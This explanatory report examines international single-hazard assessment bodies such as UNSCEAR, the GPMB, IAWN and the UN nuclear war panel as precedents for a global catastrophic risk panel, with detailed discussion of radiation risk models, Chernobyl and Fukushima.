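# International bodies that assess single hazards, as precedents for a panel on global catastrophic risk

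## What do international hazard assessment bodies do?

International hazard assessment bodies are groups of experts that study one danger on behalf of governments, or check how well governments have prepared for it. Most belong to the United Nations system or are attached to a treaty. They write reports and, for asteroids, send out alerts, but none can order a state to act.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up in 2018, warned in September 2019 that countries were not ready for a new respiratory virus other than influenza. COVID-19 broke out a few months later. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the international response to COVID-19, called the warning prescient in *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025). The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects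 of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, when governments were worried about nuclear weapons tests. According to the UN's information service in Vienna (UNIS Vienna), UNSCEAR's 1958 and 1962 reports provided the scientific basis for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, under which states agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

The GPMB's mandate ends in 2026, after eight years. In its resolution of 5 December 2025 on the effects of atomic radiation, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that UNSCEAR should continue its work.

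### Hazards, risks and extreme outcomes

A hazard is a process, event or technology that can cause harm, such as a pathogen, an asteroid or a nuclear weapon. Authors differ on which hazards could cause harm worldwide. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) lists AI, asteroid impacts, climate change, nuclear warfare, super-volcanic eruptions and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). It groups pandemics with biological and chemical warfare, and has a last entry for unknown risks.

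The harm a hazard causes also depends on vulnerability, meaning how exposed people are and how badly they would cope, so risk analysts commonly multiply hazard by vulnerability. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, give the example of a large asteroid. It leads to a global catastrophe if nobody has the technology to stop it, if the impact throws up a dust cloud over a large area, and if the dust blocks enough sunlight to disrupt the world's food supply. Someone other than the astronomers tracking the asteroid has to monitor that food supply.

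A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale. The usual threshold is the death of at least 10% of the human population, which today would be more than 800 million people. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, proposed this figure in 2016. Sundaram and Mani adopt a version of it but call it arbitrary. They make much the same criticism of an older threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses, suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a higher threshold of 25% of the population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to separate unprecedented catastrophes from ones that people have already lived through. Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an irreversible collapse of society, are usually treated as the most severe global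 catastrophic risks.

A panel that took the 10% threshold literally would have almost no past cases to learn from, and would have to reason from smaller disasters. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by Sundaram and Mani's count, and perhaps as many as 20 million, so it may pass the threshold of 10 million deaths but falls far short of 10%. The 1918 influenza also falls short, since even the highest estimate, 100 million deaths, is only 5.4% of the people then alive. The Black Death of the fourteenth century qualifies, and possibly a much-disputed population crash around the eruption of Mount Toba in the late Pleistocene.

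An extreme outcome is one far worse than the expected outcome, and either unlikely or of poorly known likelihood. The risk from volcanoes is poorly known. The philosopher Toby Ord put it at 1 in 10,000 this century, while Cassidy and Mani argued in a 2022 paper that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption in the same period is as high as 1 in 6. The estimates differ partly because Ord was estimating the chance that humanity never recovers, while Cassidy and Mani were estimating the chance of the eruption. Policymakers still have to work with two numbers more than a thousandfold apart, and Cassidy and Mani argue that funders neglect volcanoes because of the lower one.

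An assessment is a structured expert judgement of existing evidence, written for decision-makers. Assessors do not normally run new studies. A body's mandate, the written task and powers that governments or a parent organisation give it, determines what its assessors may examine. UNSCEAR received its mandate in 1955 because of the nuclear arms race. In 1973 the General Assembly asked the committee to consider radiation from all sources, so it now also reviews radon gas from rocks and the side effects of cancer treatment.

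### Assessing, advising, monitoring and warning

Most of these bodies mainly assess evidence, and UNSCEAR is the longest-running example. In 2020 it began a review of the general public's exposure to radiation, for which 57 experts from 20 countries examined data from 61 governments, the literature since 2007 and the records of eight regional and international organisations. The committee approved the result in May 2024 (*Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee*, 2024). UNSCEAR leaves the writing of safety rules to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other organisations, which take its findings into account.

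The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Its Scientific Advisory Board advises it on keeping the treaty up to date with chemistry. The board's duties, set out in the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), include reporting on new science, judging the methods that inspectors use or might use, and advising on changes to the treaty's lists of chemicals. The questions it receives can be very specific. In 2017, the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, asked the board which riot-control agents states must declare. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page lists the board's reports from 1998 up to one on artificial intelligence in March 2026.

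A monitoring body tracks how well governments and institutions are preparing, rather than how dangerous the hazard is. This was the GPMB's job, although in practice it did some of both. Its framework has 90 indicators in three groups: risk; prevention, preparedness and resilience; and impact. Monitoring can find problems that laboratory studies of a virus would not. For example, GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the announcement of its last annual report, reports that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines.

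Warning is the rarest of these jobs, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) follows a rule fixed in advance. It issues a warning when an object probably larger than 10 metres has a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes the warning to all member states. IAWN sent its first formal notification in January 2025, about the asteroid 2024 YR4. IAWN (2025) then agreed to notify again if the probability rose above 10%, or to send an all-clear if it fell below 1%. Because the threshold already existed, nobody had to argue that month about whether a 1% chance was high enough to notify governments.

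| Body | Hazard | Founded | Parent body | Main output | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Ionising radiation | 1955 | UN General Assembly | Scientific reviews of exposure and health effects | Active |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Climate change | 1988 | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme | Assessment reports, every several years | Active |
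| Ozone assessment panels | Loss of the ozone layer | 1989 | Member states of the Montreal Protocol | Assessments at least every four years | Active |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Chemical weapons | 1998 | OPCW | Advice to the Director-General | Active |
| IAWN | Asteroid impacts | Endorsed 2013, first meetings 2014 | None; the UN General Assembly endorsed it | Impact warnings | Active |
| GPMB | Pandemics | 2018 | WHO and World Bank | Annual reports on preparedness | Mandate ends in 2026 |
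| Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War | Nuclear war | 2024 | UN General Assembly | One report, due in 2027 | At work |

The OPCW's member states decided in December 1997 to have a scientific advisory board, but the Director-General appointed its first members only in July 1998 (OPCW, *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Board 2001*, 2002). The UN General Assembly endorsed the asteroid network in December 2013, and the network's steering committee first met in January 2014 (Johnson and Drolshagen, *IAWN/SMPAG Report*, 2015).

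The GPMB has no agreed successor. It asked governments to create a permanent, independent monitor of pandemic risk, but Health Policy Watch, a global health news site, has reported that the board might not be replaced.

### Who appoints the experts and who approves the report

Governments have the most direct role in UNSCEAR. The General Assembly invites states to become members, 15 of them at the start and 31 now, and each sends a delegation of scientists. At the OPCW, states nominate candidates and the Director-General appoints 25 of them for three-year terms, renewable once. They serve as independent experts but must be citizens of states that have joined the treaty. The UN Secretary-General appointed 21 scientists to the panel on nuclear war in July 2025. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a web page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the candidates came from both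 government nominations and a public call, so people could be considered even if their own governments had not nominated them. The GPMB includes politicians and heads of agencies as well as scientists. One of its co-chairs, Kolinda Grabar-Kitarović, is a former president of Croatia.

These bodies report to different audiences. UNSCEAR and the nuclear war panel report to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. The OPCW's board reports to the Director-General, who must write a response, and states receive both the report and the response through him (OPCW, 2019). The GPMB addressed political leaders at large and launched its 2026 report alongside the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, but no government had to reply.

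The bodies also differ in who has the final say over the text. On the OPCW's board and the nuclear war panel, the experts write the text and decide its conclusions. Governments have the most control at the IPCC, the UN's climate assessment body. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers before the panel publishes it. UNSCEAR falls in between. Its expert groups write drafts, which the national delegations discuss and approve for publication. This process can change the draft. The group that reviewed second cancers after radiotherapy, 37 experts from 17 countries, revised its work substantially in response to comments before the delegations approved it in 2024. But the delegates are mostly radiation scientists, so their approval differs from a negotiation among diplomats.

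A government that has approved a report's wording finds it hard to disown it later, but any delegation can hold out for softer wording. Statements about extreme outcomes are probably the most likely to be softened, because they rest on the thinnest evidence and a reluctant government can always ask for more. If experts approve their own report, they can describe the worst case plainly, but governments can then ignore it because they have not agreed to anything.

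### Why these bodies serve as precedents

A cross-hazard panel would be an international body that assesses all global catastrophic risks together, including how one can set off or worsen another. The single-hazard bodies are precedents because they have already had to settle practical questions the panel would face, such as who picks the experts, who pays for the secretariat (the permanent staff) and what governments must do with an unwelcome finding. Designs for the panel differ mainly on whether it should be federated (built from the existing bodies) or stand alone.

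One reason to assess hazards together is that some have similar effects. Rhodes and Kemp point out that a large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all cool the planet, so the world would have to prepare for much the same consequences. They found no central body with the power to foresee such risks or coordinate the response to them. At present, an asteroid network and a nuclear war panel work on the problem separately, and volcanoes have no comparable body.

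A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* looked beyond single hazards and listed 17 major threats to health over the next 75 years, with nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top (Lay, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity*). The commissioners stressed that all the threats interact and need a joint response. The list also includes aid cuts and childhood malnutrition, so it covers more than global catastrophic risk, and governments are not obliged to respond to it.

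Some experts already take part in the work of more than one official body. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists Laura Revell, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, who also sits on one of the ozone panels. UNSCEAR's expert groups include observers from WHO and the IAEA.

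## How does UNSCEAR judge the harm from radiation?

UNSCEAR grew out of a dispute about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion scatters. In March 1954 a US hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was far more powerful than its designers expected. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. On 3 December 1955 the UN General Assembly instead set up a committee to collect governments' radiation measurements, assess them and report by July 1958. Its founding members included the three countries that then had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain). Many historians think Washington and London backed the committee partly to put off demands for a ban.

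In its 1958 report the committee concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm, and perhaps harm to the exposed people themselves. It also gave rough ranges for leukaemia cases from fallout, with and without the assumption that low doses are harmless. The Soviet delegation wanted the report to call for an immediate end to tests. The majority refused because they saw this as a decision for governments, though they wrote that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit health. In its 1962 report the committee probably came as close as it ever has to recommending a policy. It wrote that nothing could effectively prevent harm from worldwide fallout, so a final end to nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations.

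Genetic damage was the main fear in those years. In its 2000 report, UNSCEAR recalled that people had once thought hereditary effects threatened the future of the human race. By then researchers had found such effects in other species but not in any exposed human population. Radiation is therefore a rare case in which an official body examined a supposed threat to all of humanity and, over four decades, found evidence that the threat was much smaller.

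### From choosing a topic to reporting to the Assembly

The committee chooses topics at its annual session in Vienna, with help from a working group of scientists from the national delegations. In 2024 the group presented assessments of three possible topics: wildlife and ecosystems, exposure before birth, and ageing. The committee judged the wildlife review urgent and asked the group whether the other two topics could fit into an already planned overview of non-cancer effects.

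An expert group searches the literature and screens it against quality criteria that UNSCEAR published in its 2017 report. The criteria include how well a study measured doses and whether something other than radiation could explain its result. Each group includes a few critical reviewers, whose job is to find faults in the draft.

A review can take years. The committee agreed to review cancer studies in 2019, assigned the work to 27 experts from eight member states, and approved the result in June 2025 after delays from COVID-19. According to its 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, there is now sufficient evidence that radiation can cause ovarian cancer, as there already was in 2006 for cancers including those of the lung, breast and thyroid. The evidence is weaker for nine other sites, including the pancreas and prostate, and inadequate for melanoma, cervical cancer and Hodgkin lymphoma.

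When the delegations discuss a draft, sometimes the main decision is about what to leave out. In 2024 they accepted that the group reviewing heart disease and stroke would not project lifetime risks, because the data varied too much from study to study. The group instead estimated what share of cases radiation explains, and found it to be under 5% at doses below 0.1 gray. (The gray is the unit of absorbed dose, explained below.)

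UNSCEAR adopts its reports in closed sessions. Scientists could attend the closed June 2025 session only by invitation, according to UNSCEAR's event page. About 180 experts from 30 member states and 10 international organisations took part the year before, according to the UN Information Service (2024). The committee can approve a scientific annex, the long technical document behind a report, subject to changes agreed at the session.

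The chair then presents a short report to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, where any UN member can comment. The Assembly "takes note" of the report in its yearly resolution, so governments never vote on the science. UNSCEAR's chair, Sarah Baatout, told the Fourth Committee that UNSCEAR had published 113 annexes and five shorter white papers by October 2024 (a UN press release reposted by EnPress Publisher).

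UNSCEAR often publishes its findings late. The General Assembly wants annexes published within 12 months of approval. The first volume of the 2024 report opens with UNSCEAR's *Deliberations of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2025). The UN's online library dates that volume to December 2025, 19 months after the session it describes.

### Members, staff and money

The committee grew to its present size in four steps, in 1973, 1986, 2011 and 2021. Belarus and Ukraine, the two countries that the Chernobyl accident contaminated most heavily, joined only in 2011, 25 years later. Scientists from non-member states can also take part in reviews, and 113 UN member states have national contacts who help collect exposure data.

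UNSCEAR's secretariat had only four staff in May 2025, one of them on long-term sick leave, and a UN hiring freeze had delayed the recruitment of a data analyst and a programme assistant. The committee is funded mainly from the UN's regular budget, which has been short of cash. In 2024 the UN released only 60% of the committee's allocation for non-staff costs, and in 2025 it capped spending at about 80% of approved budgets. Governments filled part of the gap. Three paid into a trust fund in 2025, and 17 covered their own delegates' travel.

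These shortages slow UNSCEAR's reviews. The committee reported that three reviews planned for 2020–2024 had not started by mid-2024. It has since postponed its review of the nervous system from 2027 to 2029. It did not set start dates for its reviews of the immune system and of wildlife, and planned to return to the question at its May 2026 session.

Since 1976 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has run the committee's secretariat. In June 2025 UNEP's deputy head told the committee that the secretariat would come under UNEP's chief scientist from August, with closer ties to UNEP's own programme. The committee objected that it answers to the General Assembly, and asked for a review of whether UNEP was the right host. In December 2025 the Assembly reaffirmed the committee's independent role and asked the Secretary-General to assess other arrangements as part of the UN80 reform programme. The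 Assembly has had less success in keeping the committee's posts filled.

### Dose, collective dose and the straight line

Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of the body, measured in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule per kilogram. Some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy, and some organs are more sensitive, so scientists weight the absorbed dose for both to get the effective dose, measured in sieverts (Sv). For gamma rays that reach the whole body evenly, one gray equals one sievert. Most everyday doses are in thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). UNSCEAR's 2024 estimate of the average dose from natural sources is about 3.0 mSv a year, of which radon, the related gas thoron and their decay products contribute 1.8.

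Radiation harms people in two ways. Above a threshold dose, it kills so many cells that organs fail. A smaller dose may leave a damaged cell alive, and that cell may lead to cancer decades later. Nobody can tell such a cancer from one with another cause.

Collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses in a population, measured in person-sieverts. If a million people receive 1 mSv each, the collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts. Ten thousand people receiving 100 mSv each would have the same collective dose.

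To get from doses to deaths, radiation protection relies on the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. On that assumption:

expected deaths = number of people × average dose in sieverts × risk of death per sievert

Estimates of the risk per sievert come mainly from studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers have followed about 86,500 of them, and by 2000 had found a few hundred more cancer deaths than they would otherwise expect. In 2025 UNSCEAR estimated that if 10,000 people each received 0.1 Gy, 30 to 80 of them would die of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood) in addition to the 700 to 1,700 who would anyway. That is 3–8% per gray, a range that includes the round figure of 5% per sievert that regulators commonly use.

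Critics attack the model from both sides. Ian Fairlie, a radiation consultant, argues in *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026), on the nuclear-news site, that the survivors are a poor guide to other people because they received their dose in under a second and researchers began to follow them only five years later, after many unrecorded deaths. Alex Chalmers and Ben Southwood argue in Works in Progress' *How to lie about radiation* (2026) that regulation ignores how much less harm radiation does when the dose is spread out, just as a glass of beer every night for a year does much less harm than 365 glasses at once. India's delegate made a similar case to the Fourth Committee in 2019, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 13th meeting* (2020), saying that four decades of research in Kerala, where natural radiation is high, had found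 no extra cancer and that the model needed re-examination.

UNSCEAR's 2025 review supports a straight-line relation between dose and risk more than it supports a safe threshold. The evidence of extra risk below 0.1 Gy has grown stronger, at least in some settings. The data fit a straight line for many cancers but suggest a curve for leukaemia, bone cancer and the more common skin cancers. However, a yearly dose from fallout was about a thousandth of 0.1 Gy, and at that level there is almost no direct evidence for either a straight line or a threshold.

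### Attributing harm and inferring risk

In its 2012 report, UNSCEAR separated the question of whether radiation caused an existing illness from the question of what might happen to people who receive a given dose. People often confuse the two. Doctors can answer the first question for an individual with radiation sickness, because the symptoms are distinctive and doctors can rule out other causes. They usually cannot answer it for an individual with cancer. Researchers can only show that an exposed group has more cancers than a comparable group, and only if the difference is too large to be chance. To answer the second question, scientists have to infer the risk from a model.

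Attribution fails at low doses because the extra cancer deaths are too few to stand out from chance variation. Suppose that 10% of people would die of cancer without the exposure and that 1 mSv adds 0.005 percentage points, which is what 5% per sievert implies. For the excess to be twice the standard deviation, researchers would have to follow about 144 million people until they died. They would also need to know the normal cancer rate almost exactly. Halving the dose makes the required group four times larger. Fallout is even harder to study because everyone on Earth received some, so no unexposed group exists.

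UNSCEAR concluded that researchers cannot reliably attribute an increase in disease to long-term exposure to radiation at typical natural background levels. It also advised against multiplying very low doses by large numbers of people to estimate how many will fall ill. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body that recommends dose limits, had given similar advice in 2007.

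For example, UNSCEAR's 2008 report put the world average dose from fallout in 1963, the peak year, at 0.11 mSv. Multiplying that by the about 3.2 billion people then alive gives a collective dose of 352,000 person-sieverts. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that year's fallout would cause 17,600 deaths.

The population figure is sound, but the other two inputs are less certain. UNSCEAR's 2000 report put the same peak at 0.15 mSv, which raises the answer to 24,000. The risk per sievert could be anywhere in the 3–8% range:

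| Average dose in 1963 | 3% per Sv | 5% per Sv | 8% per Sv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 mSv | 10,600 deaths | 17,600 deaths | 28,200 deaths |
| 0.15 mSv | 14,400 deaths | 24,000 deaths | 38,400 deaths |

Even this range leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is whether the line holds at such doses. If it does not, the true number could be close to zero. Nobody could check the answer, because at the cancer rates in UNSCEAR's 2025 review, between about 220 million and 540 million of those 3.2 billion people would die of solid cancers anyway.

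The method gives even stranger results for natural radiation. Applied to 8 billion people receiving 3.0 mSv a year, it gives 1.2 million deaths from each year's dose. Until 2024 UNSCEAR estimated the natural average at 2.4 mSv, and it attributed the increase largely to better methods and wider data. The revision therefore added 240,000 calculated deaths from each year's dose, although people's exposure may not have changed.

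There is still a reasonable case for multiplying tiny risks by large populations. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, even at very low doses, the deaths are real even though nobody can identify the victims, and a government that ignores them will favour polluters who spread the harm thinly. UNSCEAR accepted that public health bodies may need such projections to compare options, provided that they treat the numbers as notional and take full account of the uncertainty. The committee also infers risks itself, for stated doses. In 2025 it estimated that fewer than 12 in 10,000 male workers would die of a radiation-induced solid cancer by the age of 60 after receiving 0.1 Gy. This is a risk per person at a dose where some data exist, and UNSCEAR did not use it to project a worldwide death toll.

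A panel on global catastrophic risk would have almost no deaths to attribute, because most of the events it studied would never have happened. If it reported only what it could attribute, it would have almost nothing to report. It could, however, label its inferences clearly, as UNSCEAR does.

### Chernobyl

UNSCEAR faced its largest test after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. The committee confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 plant workers and emergency responders, 28 of whom died within months. Its 2000 report gives 30 early deaths because it includes two workers who died of other causes. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and later relocated another 220,000.

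Thyroid cancer is the clearest later effect of the Chernobyl accident. Children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. UNSCEAR counted about 1,800 cases in its 2000 report and more than 6,000 in its 2008 report, 15 of them fatal by 2005. A 2018 white paper counted nearly 20,000 cases up to 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and attributed about a quarter of the cases to radiation. Better screening and the ageing of the group account for much of the rest.

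Beyond that, the committee found in 2000 no scientific evidence of a rise in overall cancer rates or deaths linked to radiation. In its 2008 report, it declined to project deaths among people exposed to low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable.

Other groups did make projections, and got very different totals:

- In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people.
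- In 2006 WHO added about 5,000 among several million people in less contaminated areas.
- The same year a team led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis estimated about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000.
- Fairlie and the scientist David Sumner, in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament, projected 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide.

These estimates differ mostly because the groups counted different numbers of people. The projections rest on broadly similar assumptions about risk, and the totals grow as the area covered widens from around the reactor to Europe and then to the world. Fairlie and Sumner started from a worldwide collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts, which at a risk of 5% per sievert gives their lower figure of 30,000 deaths. Critics who say that UNSCEAR hides tens of thousands of deaths are therefore often referring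 to its refusal to multiply collective dose by risk in this way.

UNSCEAR's refusal leaves others to make their own claims about the harm. At the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl in April 2026, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that thousands had died and that children had developed leukaemia, the Lokmat Times reported. UNSCEAR, which reports to the Assembly, had found no apparent rise in leukaemia in its 2000 review, even among recovery workers. Ukraine proposed a white paper for the anniversary, and the committee's chair invited members to lend experts but stressed that the paper would not be a committee publication.

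### Fukushima and the charge of playing down harm

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The committee's first full assessment, in 2013, found no deaths or acute illness from radiation and predicted no discernible rise in cancer among the public. In an update in its 2020/2021 report, the committee lowered its average dose estimates. It found no documented health effects among Fukushima residents that scientists could attribute directly to radiation, and it judged that future effects were unlikely to be discernible.

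Thyroid cancer was again contested after Fukushima. The screening programme there found more than 200 confirmed or suspected cases in people who had been children or teenagers at the time of the 2011 accident. UNSCEAR concluded that radiation was not the cause. Sensitive ultrasound scans find many tiny tumours in any population, including ones that would never have caused symptoms. The estimated thyroid doses were also much lower than around Chernobyl.

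Many doctors and campaigners disbelieved the committee from the start. IPS's *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* (June 2013) reported that medical experts and civil society groups accused the UN of making inaccurate statements about lingering radioactivity in Japan and Ukraine. Some critics also pointed out that governments choose UNSCEAR's delegations, and that many of those governments run nuclear power plants. Japan had a seat on the committee and, according to the committee's chair, Gillian Hirth, contributed substantially to the fund that paid for the update.

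The committee has replied in several ways. An expert group kept checking new studies after 2013, and its white papers of 2015, 2016 and 2017 confirmed the main findings. Hirth told the Fourth Committee in 2019 that UNSCEAR's mandate was purely scientific and did not extend to advice on protection or policy. In July 2022, according to press notices from the UN Information Service, the committee sent a team to Japan for four days to present and discuss the results. The committee explained in its 2013 report that "no discernible increase" means any extra cases would be too few to detect statistically, not that there is no risk.

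That last reply answers much of the dispute. UNSCEAR estimated in 2013 that Japan's population would receive about 48,000 person-sieverts over their lifetimes. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, this implies 2,400 deaths in a country where tens of millions of people will die of cancer anyway. No study could detect them, so a scientist can accept the estimate of 2,400 and still honestly endorse the committee's "not discernible". Readers who take that phrase to mean "none" are mistaken, but a body that writes for governments and the public should expect the mistake. The complaint about funding is harder to dismiss. It doesn't show that any number is wrong, but a panel assessing a rich member's disaster would do better with money from other sources.

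A later dispute about Fukushima concerned the radioactive water that Japan was releasing into the ocean. In the Fourth Committee's October 2023 debate, one delegate called for long-term monitoring of the water, and Japan replied that it had found no anomalies (meeting coverage by the United Nations). UNSCEAR's 2024 review left the releases to a future evaluation because they began after its deadline for data.

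### Influence on standards, and on the test ban

ICRP draws on UNSCEAR's findings when it recommends dose limits, such as 1 mSv a year for the public from planned activities. The IAEA and its partners then write international safety standards, which governments turn into regulations. Eight organisations, including WHO and the International Labour Organization, sponsor the main set of standards, the International Basic Safety Standards.

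The bodies at each step work closely together. UNSCEAR's secretariat observes the IAEA's standards committees, and ICRP observers sit in some of UNSCEAR's expert groups. UNSCEAR also uses ICRP's dose quantities, and the two signed their first formal agreement in May 2024. These close ties spare governments from choosing between rival sets of figures, but an error that the organisations share might go unnoticed for a long time.

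Several governments have said they use UNSCEAR's work directly. In the 2019 debate, Pakistan said it bases its national rules on UNSCEAR's reports and IAEA standards. Ukraine uses the reports to assess long-term cancer risk after Chernobyl, and Belarus took the committee's analyses into account when it designed protection measures.

The United States, a founding member, may now move the other way, as its Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026 to rewrite its radiation protection rules. Cindy Folkers, writing for Beyond Nuclear International, which campaigns against nuclear power, objects in *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”* (2026) that the draft analysis counts greater exposure of workers and the public among the benefits. The physicist Frank von Hippel warned in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection* (2026) that the administration's dislike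 of regulation was giving visibility to a fringe theory that low doses are good for health. UNSCEAR's 2025 finding of stronger evidence for harm below 0.1 Gy is evidence against that theory, but the committee cannot make a member's regulator follow it.

The test ban is the committee's most famous claim to influence, and also the hardest to prove. Historians broadly agree that public fear of fallout pushed governments towards the treaty of August 1963, but they also give much weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both superpowers into seeking an agreement. The treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to verify a ban on them.

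The Partial Test Ban Treaty moved most testing underground, where it produced little fallout, but the arms race continued. UNSCEAR's evidence could support roughly that much, since the committee had assessed fallout and not the danger of war. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere, the last time in 1980. Even so, the average yearly dose from tests fell from its 1963 peak to about 0.005 mSv by 2000. UNSCEAR probably helped by giving both sides the same figures, which their own scientists had approved.

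### Worst-case reactor accidents

UNSCEAR appears never to have assessed a worst-case reactor accident. It studied Chernobyl and Fukushima after they happened, using measured contamination and the medical records of exposed people. The UN Information Service noted in 2024 that the committee does not assess nuclear safety or emergency planning. National regulators and the IAEA do that work. A separate UN panel is now responsible for assessing the effects of nuclear war.

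In December 2025, a General Assembly resolution encouraged UNSCEAR to be ready for unplanned work after nuclear accidents, including accidents during wars or natural disasters. This is a small step towards preparing the committee for worse events, but the work would still begin only after an accident. The committee had warned that year that uncertainty over its staff threatened its ability to do such work.

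The committee already has much of the expertise for a forward-looking assessment. Its scientists can estimate the doses people receive from a given release of radioactive material, and the 2025 cancer review gives risks by age for five regions of the world. To study a worst case, they would also need engineers to tell them how much a reactor could release, and governments willing to request the study.

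## Who assesses the effects of nuclear war?

No permanent international body has ever had the task of assessing what a nuclear war would do to the world. UNSCEAR studies radiation, but not other effects such as fires and changes to climate and food supply. Since the 1960s the UN and other organisations have set up temporary groups instead. The latest, the UN's Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, is due to report in 2027.

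Governments with nuclear weapons have not filled the gap, at least in public. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reports that in 2024 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the Defense Department's models cover blast and some fallout but not longer-term effects. Alan Robock is a climatologist who has studied the subject since the 1980s, and Zia Mian is a physicist who campaigned for the new UN panel, so neither is neutral.

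### The studies of the 1980s

Until the early 1980s, scientists who studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war worked mainly on fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. In 1983 American and Soviet researchers calculated that smoke from burning cities could be worse, blocking enough sunlight to push temperatures on land below freezing, an effect they called nuclear winter.

WHO published a report on nuclear war and health in 1984 and a second edition in 1987. Its experts estimated that an all-out war would kill more than a billion people and injure about a billion more. They concluded that no health service could cope, so prevention was the only useful response. The first edition dealt mostly with blast, burns and radiation, and the second gave more space to climate and famine.

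In 1985 the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions, published the SCOPE-ENUWAR study. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries worked on it. They found that a temperature drop of a few degrees during the growing season could ruin a harvest, and that most countries store only a few months' food. They concluded that starvation would probably kill more people than the explosions, and that many of those who starved would be in countries that had taken no part in the war.

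The UN General Assembly asked for its own study in 1985 and received it in 1988. Its experts concluded that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide, especially if it burned northern cities in summer. They saw an extreme danger even to countries far from the explosions (Diaz-Maurin, 2024, "UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war," *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

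The best-known political response came in 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Robock and colleagues believe that research on nuclear winter helped to motivate the declaration. The early papers may have done so, but the UN study could not have, because it came out in 1988. After the Cold War most scientists left the subject for nearly two decades, and the UN did not return to it until 2024.

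### Resolution 79/238 and its opponents

In resolution 79/238, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), the UN General Assembly created a panel to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later. The panel must cover local, regional and planetary effects, and identify where scientists agree and where they need to do more research. It may commission new studies, including modelling. Scientists who advise the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, recommended a new study in December 2023, and Ireland and New Zealand took the proposal to the General Assembly.

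The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed the proposal in November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions. Britain, France and Russia cast the three votes against it both times. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained, and the United States abstained in the committee and did not vote in December. According to the Assembly's voting record, 20 of the 29 abstentions in December came from NATO members, while nine others, including Germany, Canada and Norway, voted in favour.

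David Riley, Britain's disarmament ambassador, explained his country's vote by arguing that states had recognised the devastating consequences of nuclear war since 1968 and that a panel could produce no "new" evidence. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, he also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and hoped that voluntary contributions would fund it. France and Russia gave no official reasons for their votes, according to Diaz-Maurin.

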